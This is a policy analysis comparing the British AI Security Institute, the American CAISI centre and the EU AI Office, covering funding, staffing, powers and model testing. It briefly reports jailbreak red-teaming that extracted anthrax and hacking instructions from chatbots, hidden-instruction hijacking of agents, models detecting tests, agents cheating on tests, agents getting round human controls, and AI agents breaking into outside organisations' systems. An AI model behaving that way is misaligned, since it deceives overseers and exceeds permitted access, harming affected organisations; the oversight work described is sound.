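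Researchers also needed a great deal of computing power to study models' inner workings or retrain them. Downing Street's data science team supplied computing at first, and the taskforce helped the department and the University of Bristol set up Isambard-AI, a national supercomputer for AI research.

Britain got access to unreleased models through promises from AI companies. By June 2023, leading companies had agreed to give the taskforce early or priority access, and Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI later agreed at Bletchley Park to cooperate on safety tests. A law requiring access would have taken much longer. The companies got free testing from people with links to the intelligence agencies, and perhaps hoped that cooperating would make a law less likely.

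### What the institute does with its access

Some of the institute's researchers form a red team, which attacks a model's safeguards the way a criminal might. In May 2026, four of them asked a chatbot for help making an anthrax weapon. It refused, so they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it gave them instructions. The same team took about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. The institute gives the results to the developer, which tries to fix the weakness and reports back.

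Other tests measure a model's capabilities rather than its safeguards. In one, the model has to break into a simulated company network, an attack with 32 steps that would take a skilled human about 20 hours. In the spring of 2026, the institute found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could do it much faster. It also studies whether models can detect a test and change their behaviour in response, which would make every other test less reliable.

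In May 2024 the institute released Inspect, the software it uses to run its tests, for free. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AI safety non-profits around the world have adopted the institute's tools. The institute also publishes a *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which uses its test results to show how models' abilities and safeguards are changing. It has also compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which companies keep on their own computers. Two recent Chinese open models matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A government that finds a dangerous ability in a closed model therefore has perhaps half a year before that ability is freely available.

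The institute's best-known test is of Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 but did not release to the public because it feared the model could find and exploit flaws in networks around the world. The institute was the only government organisation outside the United States with access for safety testing. It published its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely. The testing may have taken longer than six days, since the institute could have had the model before the announcement. But few government bodies publish technical findings on anything within a week of its becoming public.

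The institute's effect on companies' decisions is harder to judge. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call it highly effective and credit its pre-deployment testing with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities. Companies have strengthened safeguards in response to its findings. But the institute has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested, so developers have not been fixing weaknesses fast enough to produce a model that withstands its attacks. Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos is weak evidence that the institute influences releases, because Anthropic made that decision before the institute had published anything about it.

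By May 2026 the government had backed the institute with £360 million. This appears to cover several years, so it is not directly comparable with the roughly $10 million its American counterpart was due to receive in 2026, but the British institute is clearly better funded.

### Access without a law

A company can refuse the institute's requests at any time. In 2024 a committee of MPs found that some developers had not given the institute access to models before release, despite the agreement at Bletchley Park. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that the committee asked the next government to identify any company that had refused.

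Relations seem to have improved. According to Westminster Brief, a minister told the Commons on 20 May 2026 that the institute was one of the only labs in the world to have "engaged with all the frontier companies" before they deployed models. But engaging with a company can mean less than testing each of its models. The institute's researchers receive no information about how the leading models are trained, and they share many results only with companies and certain government agencies, so outsiders cannot check whether the institute asked for more than it got.

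The Institute can test open-weight models without permission because anyone can download them. But it can do so only after release, when nobody can recall the copies.

The Labour government that took office in July 2024 planned to change this. According to ControlAI, a campaign group, its technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said Labour would work to make the companies' commitments mandatory, and the government later promised to make the institute a statutory body. The planned law lapsed. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, a junior minister replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems "at the point of use" (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

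That policy adds AI to the mandates of existing regulators. This makes sense for many uses of AI, since a medicines regulator knows more about diagnosis than an AI laboratory does. But it works badly for a general-purpose model that might help someone attack a power grid, because the danger exists before anyone has put the model to a regulated use. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026) found that many regulators covered some harms from AI but that no single body coordinated them.

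### The host department disappears

On 22 July 2026 Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and divided its work among other departments. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) placed the institute in the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's work. Two days later the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* placed it more precisely in the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, a new body that combines Downing Street with the core of the Cabinet Office. At the end of November the institute's website still listed it under the abolished department.

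Since no statute tied the institute to a department, Burnham could move it with an announcement, and could have closed it the same way. It has nevertheless survived under three prime ministers from two parties. The Vaccine Taskforce stopped being a separate body about two years after it began, once the emergency had passed. AI security, however, has become more urgent every year, which has probably protected the institute better than its legal position could.

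The institute now shares an office with Burnham's AI Taskforce, which has little in common with the 2023 taskforce despite its name. The new taskforce's job is to use AI to increase growth and improve public services, and to lead AI adoption across the public sector. Patrick Vallance, who proposed the Vaccine Taskforce in 2020, chairs it and reports directly to the prime minister. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, leads it and attends Cabinet.

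This arrangement puts the people who test AI alongside the people who promote it, as the Atomic Energy Commission and Japan's economy ministry did with nuclear power. The conflict is milder because the institute approves nothing, so nobody can press it to grant a licence. Ministers could still press it to keep an awkward test result private. The move did not create this problem, since the institute's old department also promoted the AI industry. Being near the prime minister also makes it easier for the institute to be heard.

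The institute lost one of its personal links to Downing Street soon afterwards. Jade Leung had been its chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser. She stepped back from both full-time jobs at the end of September for personal reasons and became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the new taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

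Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the Budget of 28 October gave the institute another £120 million, equal to a third of its earlier backing, and put £100 million into a new laboratory for AI and biosecurity. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had recently been involved in security incidents during testing, so the government was spending while public attention was high. Burnham's office later put the Budget's wider package, which includes cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, at £500 million.

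### The MPs' proposal for a regulator

Ministers were less decided about new laws. Narayan told a Commons committee in September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) quoted Narayan promising to "legislate wherever necessary". It also said ministers would consider using a cyber security bill already before Parliament to get serious AI incidents and near misses reported. The bill mainly protects essential services such as hospitals and energy. The announced measures would not require developers to submit models for testing.

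The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, eleven MPs from three parties, went much further on 18 November. It had heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who left over safety concerns, then from companies, the institute and officials. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praises the institute's "invaluable work" but lists ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety. Several of them bear directly on the institute:

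- Nobody has a statutory power to demand access to a model.
- Developers do not have to report incidents, and nobody independently verifies their safety claims.
- The controls on how companies train models, contain them and use them internally before release are too weak.
- Nobody can restrict or halt a model's deployment.

The committee also wants stronger safeguards for releases that cannot be reversed, such as those of open-weight models, and better protection for whistleblowers. It proposes a regulator separate from the institute, with the power to halt models.

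There is a good case for keeping testing separate from enforcement. Companies probably hand over unreleased models more readily because the institute cannot punish them for what it finds. If a failed test could lead directly to a ban, developers would have reason to send lawyers instead of engineers to meetings with the institute. Enforcement would also compete with research, because a regulator has to decide cases by a deadline and ministers can count the decisions. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that attention would then shift from studying new dangers to deciding cases. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission was preoccupied with licensing in much this way before Three Mile Island.

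Separating testing from approval also leaves someone free to criticise. An agency that approves a model based on its own tests has reason to defend those tests later, just as the American office that developed radiation portals had reason to want good results from them.

ControlAI, by contrast, wants the institute itself to become an independent regulator with power to enforce safety standards. Its plan placed the regulator under a department that Burnham has since abolished, but that would be easy to change. A good reason for the plan is that few people can test a frontier model, and a separate regulator would compete with the institute to hire them. A regulator without its own experts would struggle to defend a test result that a developer disputed. If the institute's findings regularly led to orders from the regulator, companies might treat the two as one body anyway.

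Britain could get much of the benefit of both plans if a regulator could demand access to models and the institute tested them. The institute would keep its research staff and no longer depend on companies' goodwill for access, though companies might then give it only what the law required. The committee also lists access and the power to halt separately, so Parliament could legislate for access first if ministers could not agree on the rest.

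Both powers would be more limited than they sound. The committee acknowledges that American and Chinese firms develop most of the advanced models, outside Britain's jurisdiction. A British order might keep a model off the British market, but it could not stop an American company from training it or using it internally. A company might also decide that delaying or skipping a British release was cheaper than complying.

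### The letter of 29 November

Eleven days after the MPs' report came out, the institute's two directors wrote to Burnham. The next day he quoted from de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) before the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of other Commons committees, and published it that afternoon. The directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models. The prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement had therefore "come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The directors were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be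 adequate for much more capable systems.

This was a blunt warning from a unit that shares an office with the government's AI promoters, and Burnham chose to publicise it. So far, the move to the centre does not seem to have silenced the institute.

*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) set out the response on 30 November. Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI and will seek an international agreement when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The institute will publish details of proposed international standards and offer its expertise to other countries. Burnham had probably settled most of this before the letter, since a government seldom prepares such a package in a day. The institute may still have shaped it, since he had also been talking to its staff.

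Burnham's statement is also the closest thing so far to a reply to the MPs. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee behind the report, wrote in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) that the prime minister had picked up many of its principles. Like the report, Burnham wants developers to report incidents quickly and independent experts to check how they manage risks. But he asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with testing. He did not announce a law to compel access or a regulator that could halt a model. Governments normally have two months to answer a committee's report, so the formal reply is due in January 2027.

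## The US AI safety centre in the Commerce Department

The United States and Britain announced AI safety institutes in the same week of November 2023, and both made them dedicated units inside existing departments. Three years later the American body is on its third name, has no permanent director and gets roughly a sixth to an eighth of the British one's funding, although American companies build most of the leading models. Its technical staff are well regarded and still test those models. But in June 2026 President Trump gave security agencies the lead on testing AI for hacking ability, and the centre's tests seem to have had little influence on the government's decision that month to tell a company to withdraw a model.

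### Why the government chose NIST

President Biden's administration put the institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that has worked on measurement and technical standards for over a century. NIST regulates hardly anyone, so companies can show it a product without much fear of punishment. It had already published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks in January 2023, which many organisations adopted. Testing AI models was therefore fairly close to NIST's mission, and the department could open the institute without waiting for Congress.

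In a letter asking House appropriators for more money for NIST, the advocacy group ARI (2026) called the agency "trusted and impartial". Universities, companies and other campaign groups also signed the letter. Some praise was to be expected in a funding request, but OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, also urged the government to strengthen the centre in 2026. Industries seldom ask for stronger oversight, though this centre is easier for them to support because it cannot forbid anything.

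The centre's main weakness is that no company has to show it a model and no official has to act on what it finds. It also has to hire on government pay. The ordinary federal scale in Washington stopped at $195,200 in 2025, according to IFP, a think tank, and NIST needs special hiring powers to pay senior researchers more. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wants to bring in talented people for "tours of duty", much as ARPA did, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Pay probably doesn't explain why Britain's institute has more people, since its usual maximum is £145,000, but it has the money for more salaries.

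### Three names in three years

Trump rescinded Biden's main executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The institute stayed open, but in June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and directed it more towards national security and foreign AI. A NIST presentation (2026) listed five areas of focus. The first two were spreading AI through the American economy and getting other countries to adopt American AI. The other three were competition with China, secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries.

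The centre took its latest name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in the autumn of 2026. Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and on 29 September he signed an order called *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. Agencies have been changing their wording to match, as NASA explains in an update to Friesen's *What is Super Intelligence?* (2024). The term covers AI in general, so the new name does not mean the centre studies only superhuman systems.

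According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre leads unclassified evaluations and focuses on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. These two duties create a mild form of the conflict between promoting and regulating an industry, because a worrying test result could help a foreign government justify new rules.

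The centre's work has changed less than its stated purpose. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, cites two people familiar with the centre who said it was still testing frontier models as it had under Biden. In October the centre and two security agencies published guidance on AI agents that get round human controls, a subject central to what people meant by AI safety in 2023. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for companies whose agents take "significant uninstructed actions" of this kind. It recommends that companies be able to detect such an agent, shut it down, check its containment before restarting it and notify the government.

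### How much money the centre has

Published figures for the centre's budget differ because they count different things.

| Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $10 million | Congress's appropriation for the 2026 financial year, the same as in the two years before |
| $11 million | The current figure in NIST's plans for 2027 |
| About $15 million | The appropriation plus half of a $10 million loan spread over 2025 and 2026 |
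| $27 million or $28 million | The White House's request for 2027 |

The loan came from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for improvements to federal technology. It covered the period to September 2026, so without a larger appropriation the centre's funding would fall back to about $10 million a year. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts the 2027 request at $28 million, while IFP puts it at $27 million. Comparisons with Britain depend on whether the source counts the loan. Transformer counts it and says the British institute has almost six times the centre's funding. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story, uses the $10 million figure and says the British budget is about eight times as large.

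IFP notes that Congress appropriated "up to" $10 million for the centre, which sets a maximum, whereas a ring-fenced budget would set a minimum. The 2027 request would more than double the centre's funding while cutting NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. This might make the centre unpopular with other NIST staff.

IFP estimates that a minimal version of the centre would cost $26 million a year, and that doing everything the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 asks of it would cost $84 million. The White House's request would therefore pay for little more than the minimum. IFP campaigns for a larger centre, but it based its estimates on staffing at similar organisations. It also calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match the share of government spending that Britain devotes to its equivalent centre.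 This comparison is less persuasive, because testing a model doesn't cost more in a bigger country.

Transformer reports that the British institute has more than three times the centre's staff. The British institute has over 100 technical staff, so the centre probably has a few dozen. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who used to lead work at OpenAI on making language models behave as intended.

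### What companies let it see

The institute's first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, made in 2024, gave it access to major new models before and after release. By March 2026 NIST counted three agreements with frontier developers. These allow the centre to attack a model's safeguards without breaking the developer's terms of service, and it reports its findings in confidence. It also led a taskforce on AI and national security whose members included the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects government systems, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

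Confidential reporting makes the centre's influence hard to judge. According to Transformer, OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found but none that the American centre found. The centre may have found some and reported them privately, but outsiders cannot credit it for those.

Most of the model tests CAISI has published are of Chinese models. CAISI (2026) judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to be about as capable overall as a model OpenAI had released six months earlier, and found that it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot. In the British institute's 32-step simulated attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5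 for the best American models, though it finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The assessment was published a week after the model's release and four days before Moonshot planned to let anyone download it, after which nobody would be able to recall it.

The centre also studies how to test AI systems. It built a copy of Google's office software, filled it with thousands of invented files, and used it to measure how easily hidden instructions could hijack an AI agent. Another project looked at how agents cheat on tests to get higher scores.

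### A director for four days

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, to lead the centre, then replaced him within days with another scientist, Chris Fall. Transformer says Burns was four days into the job. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that he was still being onboarded when the department decided to choose someone else. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* summarises a different account from The Washington Post, in which the White House had Burns removed after realising that he had worked for Anthropic.

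The administration was in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". The department presumably knew where Burns had worked when it chose him, so the Post's account is more plausible. Ian Hogarth owned shares in Anthropic when Britain's government hired him, and it required him only to agree to sell them. Many of the people best qualified to run an AI testing centre have worked for the companies it tests, so the job becomes much harder to fill if a past employer can disqualify them.

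In May the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the centre's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, without explanation. The removal does not show that the agreements had ended.

### The June executive order

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April caught much of the government unprepared. According to IFP, the White House hurriedly set up an interagency task force, and CISA, which helps defend the country's critical infrastructure, still had no access to the model weeks later. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, worried about what Mythos could do to banks. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was receptive to these concerns.

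On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Its text, in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days for two tasks:

- They had to develop a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
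- They had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

This section of the order cannot be used to create mandatory licensing, and the three lead agencies only have to consult NIST. The NSA and CISA had been members of the taskforce that the centre chaired, so the order roughly reversed their roles and the centre's in cyber testing. The classified process does not cover biological or chemical risks, so the centre has a clearer role there.

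The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing appropriations and leaves it unclear who should do some of the technical work. It also warns that the framework will have gaps if major developers decline to take part.

Later in June the government told Anthropic to shut off its new model, Fable 5. A Wall Street Journal reporter told PBS (*Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*) that officials feared users could bypass the safeguards meant to prevent cyberattacks and bioweapons, and that there was no known precedent. The Commerce Department formally made the decision, using export controls. The centre appears to have tested the model a few days earlier, but Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle for influence among Bessent, Wiles, other officials and business leaders.

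The American government could thus get a frontier model withdrawn quickly, without a new agency or a law written for AI. Five months later, British MPs were still asking for a power to halt models. But the American officials who used their power were not the ones who understood the tests, and a company has little reason to improve its test results if the decision depends on who has influence with the president.

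### Did the centre stop publishing?

On 9 June The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the order took effect (summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). Some in the administration thought the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing.

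ABC News still said in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. That is too broad, because NIST has posted several of its publications since June:

| Date in 2026 | Publication |
|---|---|
| 17 July | Assessment of GLM-5.2 |
| 23 July | Joint assessment of Kimi K3 with Britain's institute |
| After 14 August | A post on GLM-5.3, another Chinese model |
| October | Incident guidance with the NSA and CISA |
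| 24 November | Draft guidance on measuring how much AI adds to what people can do |

The last of these, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is open for public comment until 22 February 2027.

None of these is a report on an American model. But NIST's list has no such report from the year before the halt either. The latest is a joint pre-deployment test with Britain from late 2024. The instruction may therefore have changed little, or it may have blocked reports that were about to appear.

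In 2025 the centre reported that DeepSeek's models repeated Chinese government narratives, and the AI Action Plan told it to publish such findings "as appropriate". But the subject disappeared from the main findings it posted on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

Members of Congress from both parties objected. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June. He praised the NSA's "world-class cybersecurity expertise" but asked them to let the centre publish where possible, arguing that published findings help other researchers and steer businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on a House committee that deals with China, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August. He asked him to justify the changes of director, the deleted web pages and the blocked reports, and to say whether the centre would test future Chinese models for propaganda.

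By then Fall had left too. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he resigned in July after three months and that Arvind Raman, who had been NIST's director for only three weeks, became acting head. The Commerce Department expected to name a permanent head within weeks, but the post was still vacant in November.

The White House finished the voluntary testing framework in August. It had not released the framework by 10 September, CBS News reported, so outsiders could not see the classified tests or the terms on which companies took part.

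### The Super Intelligence Force

At the end of September Trump hosted the heads of AI companies at the White House and said they had signed a voluntary accord to police themselves. The administration has not explained how it will check that they do.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate the government's work on AI. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists other members, all of whom already had government jobs: the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. The group reports to Trump and Wiles. It is a coordinating body, like the White House office that Tom Ridge found too weak in 2001, but Clayton has the advantage of already running an office with its own staff and budget.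 Including the personnel chief might also help with hiring.

A month later, two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that people at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, which formally remains part of NIST.

### What closeness to the White House might bring

There are good reasons to involve security agencies. They have people with clearances and classified knowledge of how foreign governments attack networks, and a centre with a few dozen staff could not build the same expertise quickly. Some results should stay secret, since a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help criminals copy the attack. Being near the president could bring the centre attention and money, as some people told the Associated Press. ARPA and Britain's Vaccine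 Taskforce both depended on that kind of support.

Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress the centre's findings to please the technology industry. So far the White House seems to have controlled the centre more than sponsored it. Rishi Sunak, by contrast, gave Britain's taskforce money, a senior official and direct access to him. The White House asked Congress for more money for the centre before Mythos, but since then White House officials have reportedly had one director removed and told the centre to stop publishing.

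The NSA also has its own interests. It is part of the Pentagon, and on 5 June Trump told the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. The NSA would therefore be assessing products that its own department wants to use, including those of Anthropic, with which the Pentagon was in dispute. Anthropic could reasonably wonder whether the dispute had influenced an unfavourable result.

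Secrecy makes such suspicions hard to settle. Congress's auditors publicly reported that the Homeland Security Department's tests of its radiation portals were weak, but far fewer people can check a classified benchmark. None of this shows that anyone has altered the centre's results. The centre could best ease the concern by publishing a critical report on a leading American model, which it has not done under Trump.

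### Bills to protect and enlarge the centre

No statute establishes the centre, so a commerce secretary could close it as easily as Lutnick renamed it. The AI Security and Innovation Act, sponsored by the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, would write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year. It would also order a study of whether to move the centre from NIST to another Commerce office or make it a separate agency within the department. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in late June. The bill will lapse unless the full House and the Senate pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

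Obernolte thinks the centre will eventually need close to $100 million a year. FedScoop reports that he proposed that sum in committee but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what the centre would need. Transformer attributes the withdrawal to a House rule that kept the bill from going above $20 million. Either figure would only authorise spending, and appropriators would still have to provide the money. Congress ordered NASA's asteroid survey in 2005, but the survey went years without substantial funding.

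Other proposals would change more:

- The Great American AI Act, a draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would authorise $100 million and move the centre out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. The centre would license private auditors, and frontier developers would have to hire one, though they could ignore the auditor's advice. The sponsors had not introduced the draft by July. Most Democrats objected to how far it would override state AI laws, so the sponsors have tried to pass parts of it separately.
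- The EPIC Act would create a foundation through which companies and philanthropists could pay for fellowships and joint projects at NIST. Its sponsors have reintroduced it in the current Congress. It could help with recruitment, but a testing body that took money from AI companies would need strict rules about conflicts of interest.
- Some lawmakers have discussed moving the centre to the Energy, State or Defense Department, because its safety work could clash with the Commerce Department's mission of economic growth. The Energy Department has supercomputers and experience with national security work.

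A statute would make the centre harder to close and might help it recruit, but it would not stop the White House from choosing its director or holding back its reports. Congress could address the withholding of reports by requiring the centre to publish its findings, with dangerous details in a classified annex.

Full independence may no longer be possible for a federal agency. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, so Congress should not rely on them alone for neutral testing. It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each, so that developers could no longer choose their own. The clearinghouse would still face some of the same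 political pressure, because it would be a federal body.

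## The EU AI Office and other national AI institutes

Between November 2023 and February 2025, at least ten governments set up or designated a body to study the safety of frontier AI. Britain and the United States gave theirs technical staff but no legal powers. The European Union gave its AI Office strong powers over developers, but the Office has struggled to hire enough people to use them. Most other governments attached a small institute to an existing organisation, such as a research agency or university.

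### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), enforces the parts of the AI Act that cover developers of general-purpose AI models. The Act has been in force since August 2024. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that all these developers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training material. Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

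Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers, each stronger than the one before:

- Under Article 91, the Office can require a developer to hand over technical documents and other information.
- Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents are insufficient or its scientific panel warns of a systemic risk. It can ask for access to the model, including the source code.
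- Under Article 93, it can tell a developer to reduce a risk and, in extreme cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Commission can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion. If a company offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the case.

These powers took a long time to come into force. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and created the Office in January 2024. Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Britain's taskforce, which did not need legislation, had tested an unreleased model within a year of its chair's appointment.

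During the year without enforcement, the Office relied on a voluntary code of practice that shows developers how to comply. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code, but Meta did not. Companies that did not sign can expect more questions from the Office.

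Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains that a package of amendments, the AI Omnibus, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027, and to August 2028 where the AI is part of a regulated product. The package did not change the date for general-purpose models. The AI Office now also supervises products whose maker developed the underlying model, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

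National authorities supervise most other AI products, and many governments are giving this job to existing regulators. They have been slower than the Office. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which body would be its point of contact, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a Chinese business report.

### Hiring under Commission rules

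Euronews (2024) described the EU AI Office as a restructuring of a Commission unit that already dealt with AI, and reported plans for 140 staff, about 80 of them still to be recruited.

| Date | Staff | Plan at the time |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | About 60 | 140 in total |
| About September 2025 | More than 125 | 35 more by the end of the year |
| November 2025 | | 53 more, to centralise enforcement |
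| July 2026 | 145 | 38 more, if the EU's 2027 budget allows |

The 2025 figures come from Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* and Bertuzzi's (2025) *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*. The Office passed its first hiring target but missed its target for the end of 2025, and was still about 15 people short seven months after that deadline. Press accounts differ on the latest 38 posts. McNeil's (2026) *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* describes them as a new team that would begin monitoring companies. Soares reports that the Commission had only proposed them, which fits better with the EU's budget calendar.

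The total also overstates how many people supervise developers. In July 2026 the Office had 34 people in its compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team, together about half its staff. Many of the others promote AI research and the use of AI in industry, so the Office combines promotion and regulation, as the Atomic Energy Commission did. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told a member of the European Parliament that the safety unit had more than 40 people, most with technical backgrounds, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Axel Voss, another member of the Parliament, wants at least 200 people in the two teams.

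Transformer describes several obstacles to hiring at the EU AI Office. Advertised salaries ran from $55,000 to $120,000. EU staff pay little tax on them, but leading AI companies can offer more than $1 million. Applicants need EU citizenship, and officials feel political pressure to balance nationalities. Hiring takes months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Britain's institute pays more and can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. At least two of the Office's staff moved there in 2025.

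The Office has still attracted some strong researchers, including people from Google, Oxford University and the British institute, but senior posts stayed empty for a long time. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the Commission did not announce the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, until around the start of enforcement in summer 2026.

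The Office's small budget is also part of the problem. Transformer put it at €46.5 million, less than half of what Britain's taskforce started with. The Office's powers are better protected than the British institute's because they are set in statute, but the statute does not pay for staff. Funding for the extra posts has to compete with other spending in the EU's annual budget.

### The first four months of enforcement

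The Office used its new powers quickly. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, found them more demanding than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested.

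By then the Office had a difficult case. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic then reported that its models had got into three organisations' systems during testing. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post. In September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

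Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews story, says the Office sent both companies requests about the incidents because it judged that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. This is a clear advantage over the British and American bodies, which have to accept what a company chooses to show them. By late November the Commission had followed up, asking how many incidents had happened, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

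Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act generally exempts testing done before a model's release, according to a New York Times article summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). If that reading is right, the Office's powers are strongest over models already on sale and much weaker during development, when nobody yet knows what a model can do. Britain's institute, by contrast, often tests models before release, but only when companies agree.

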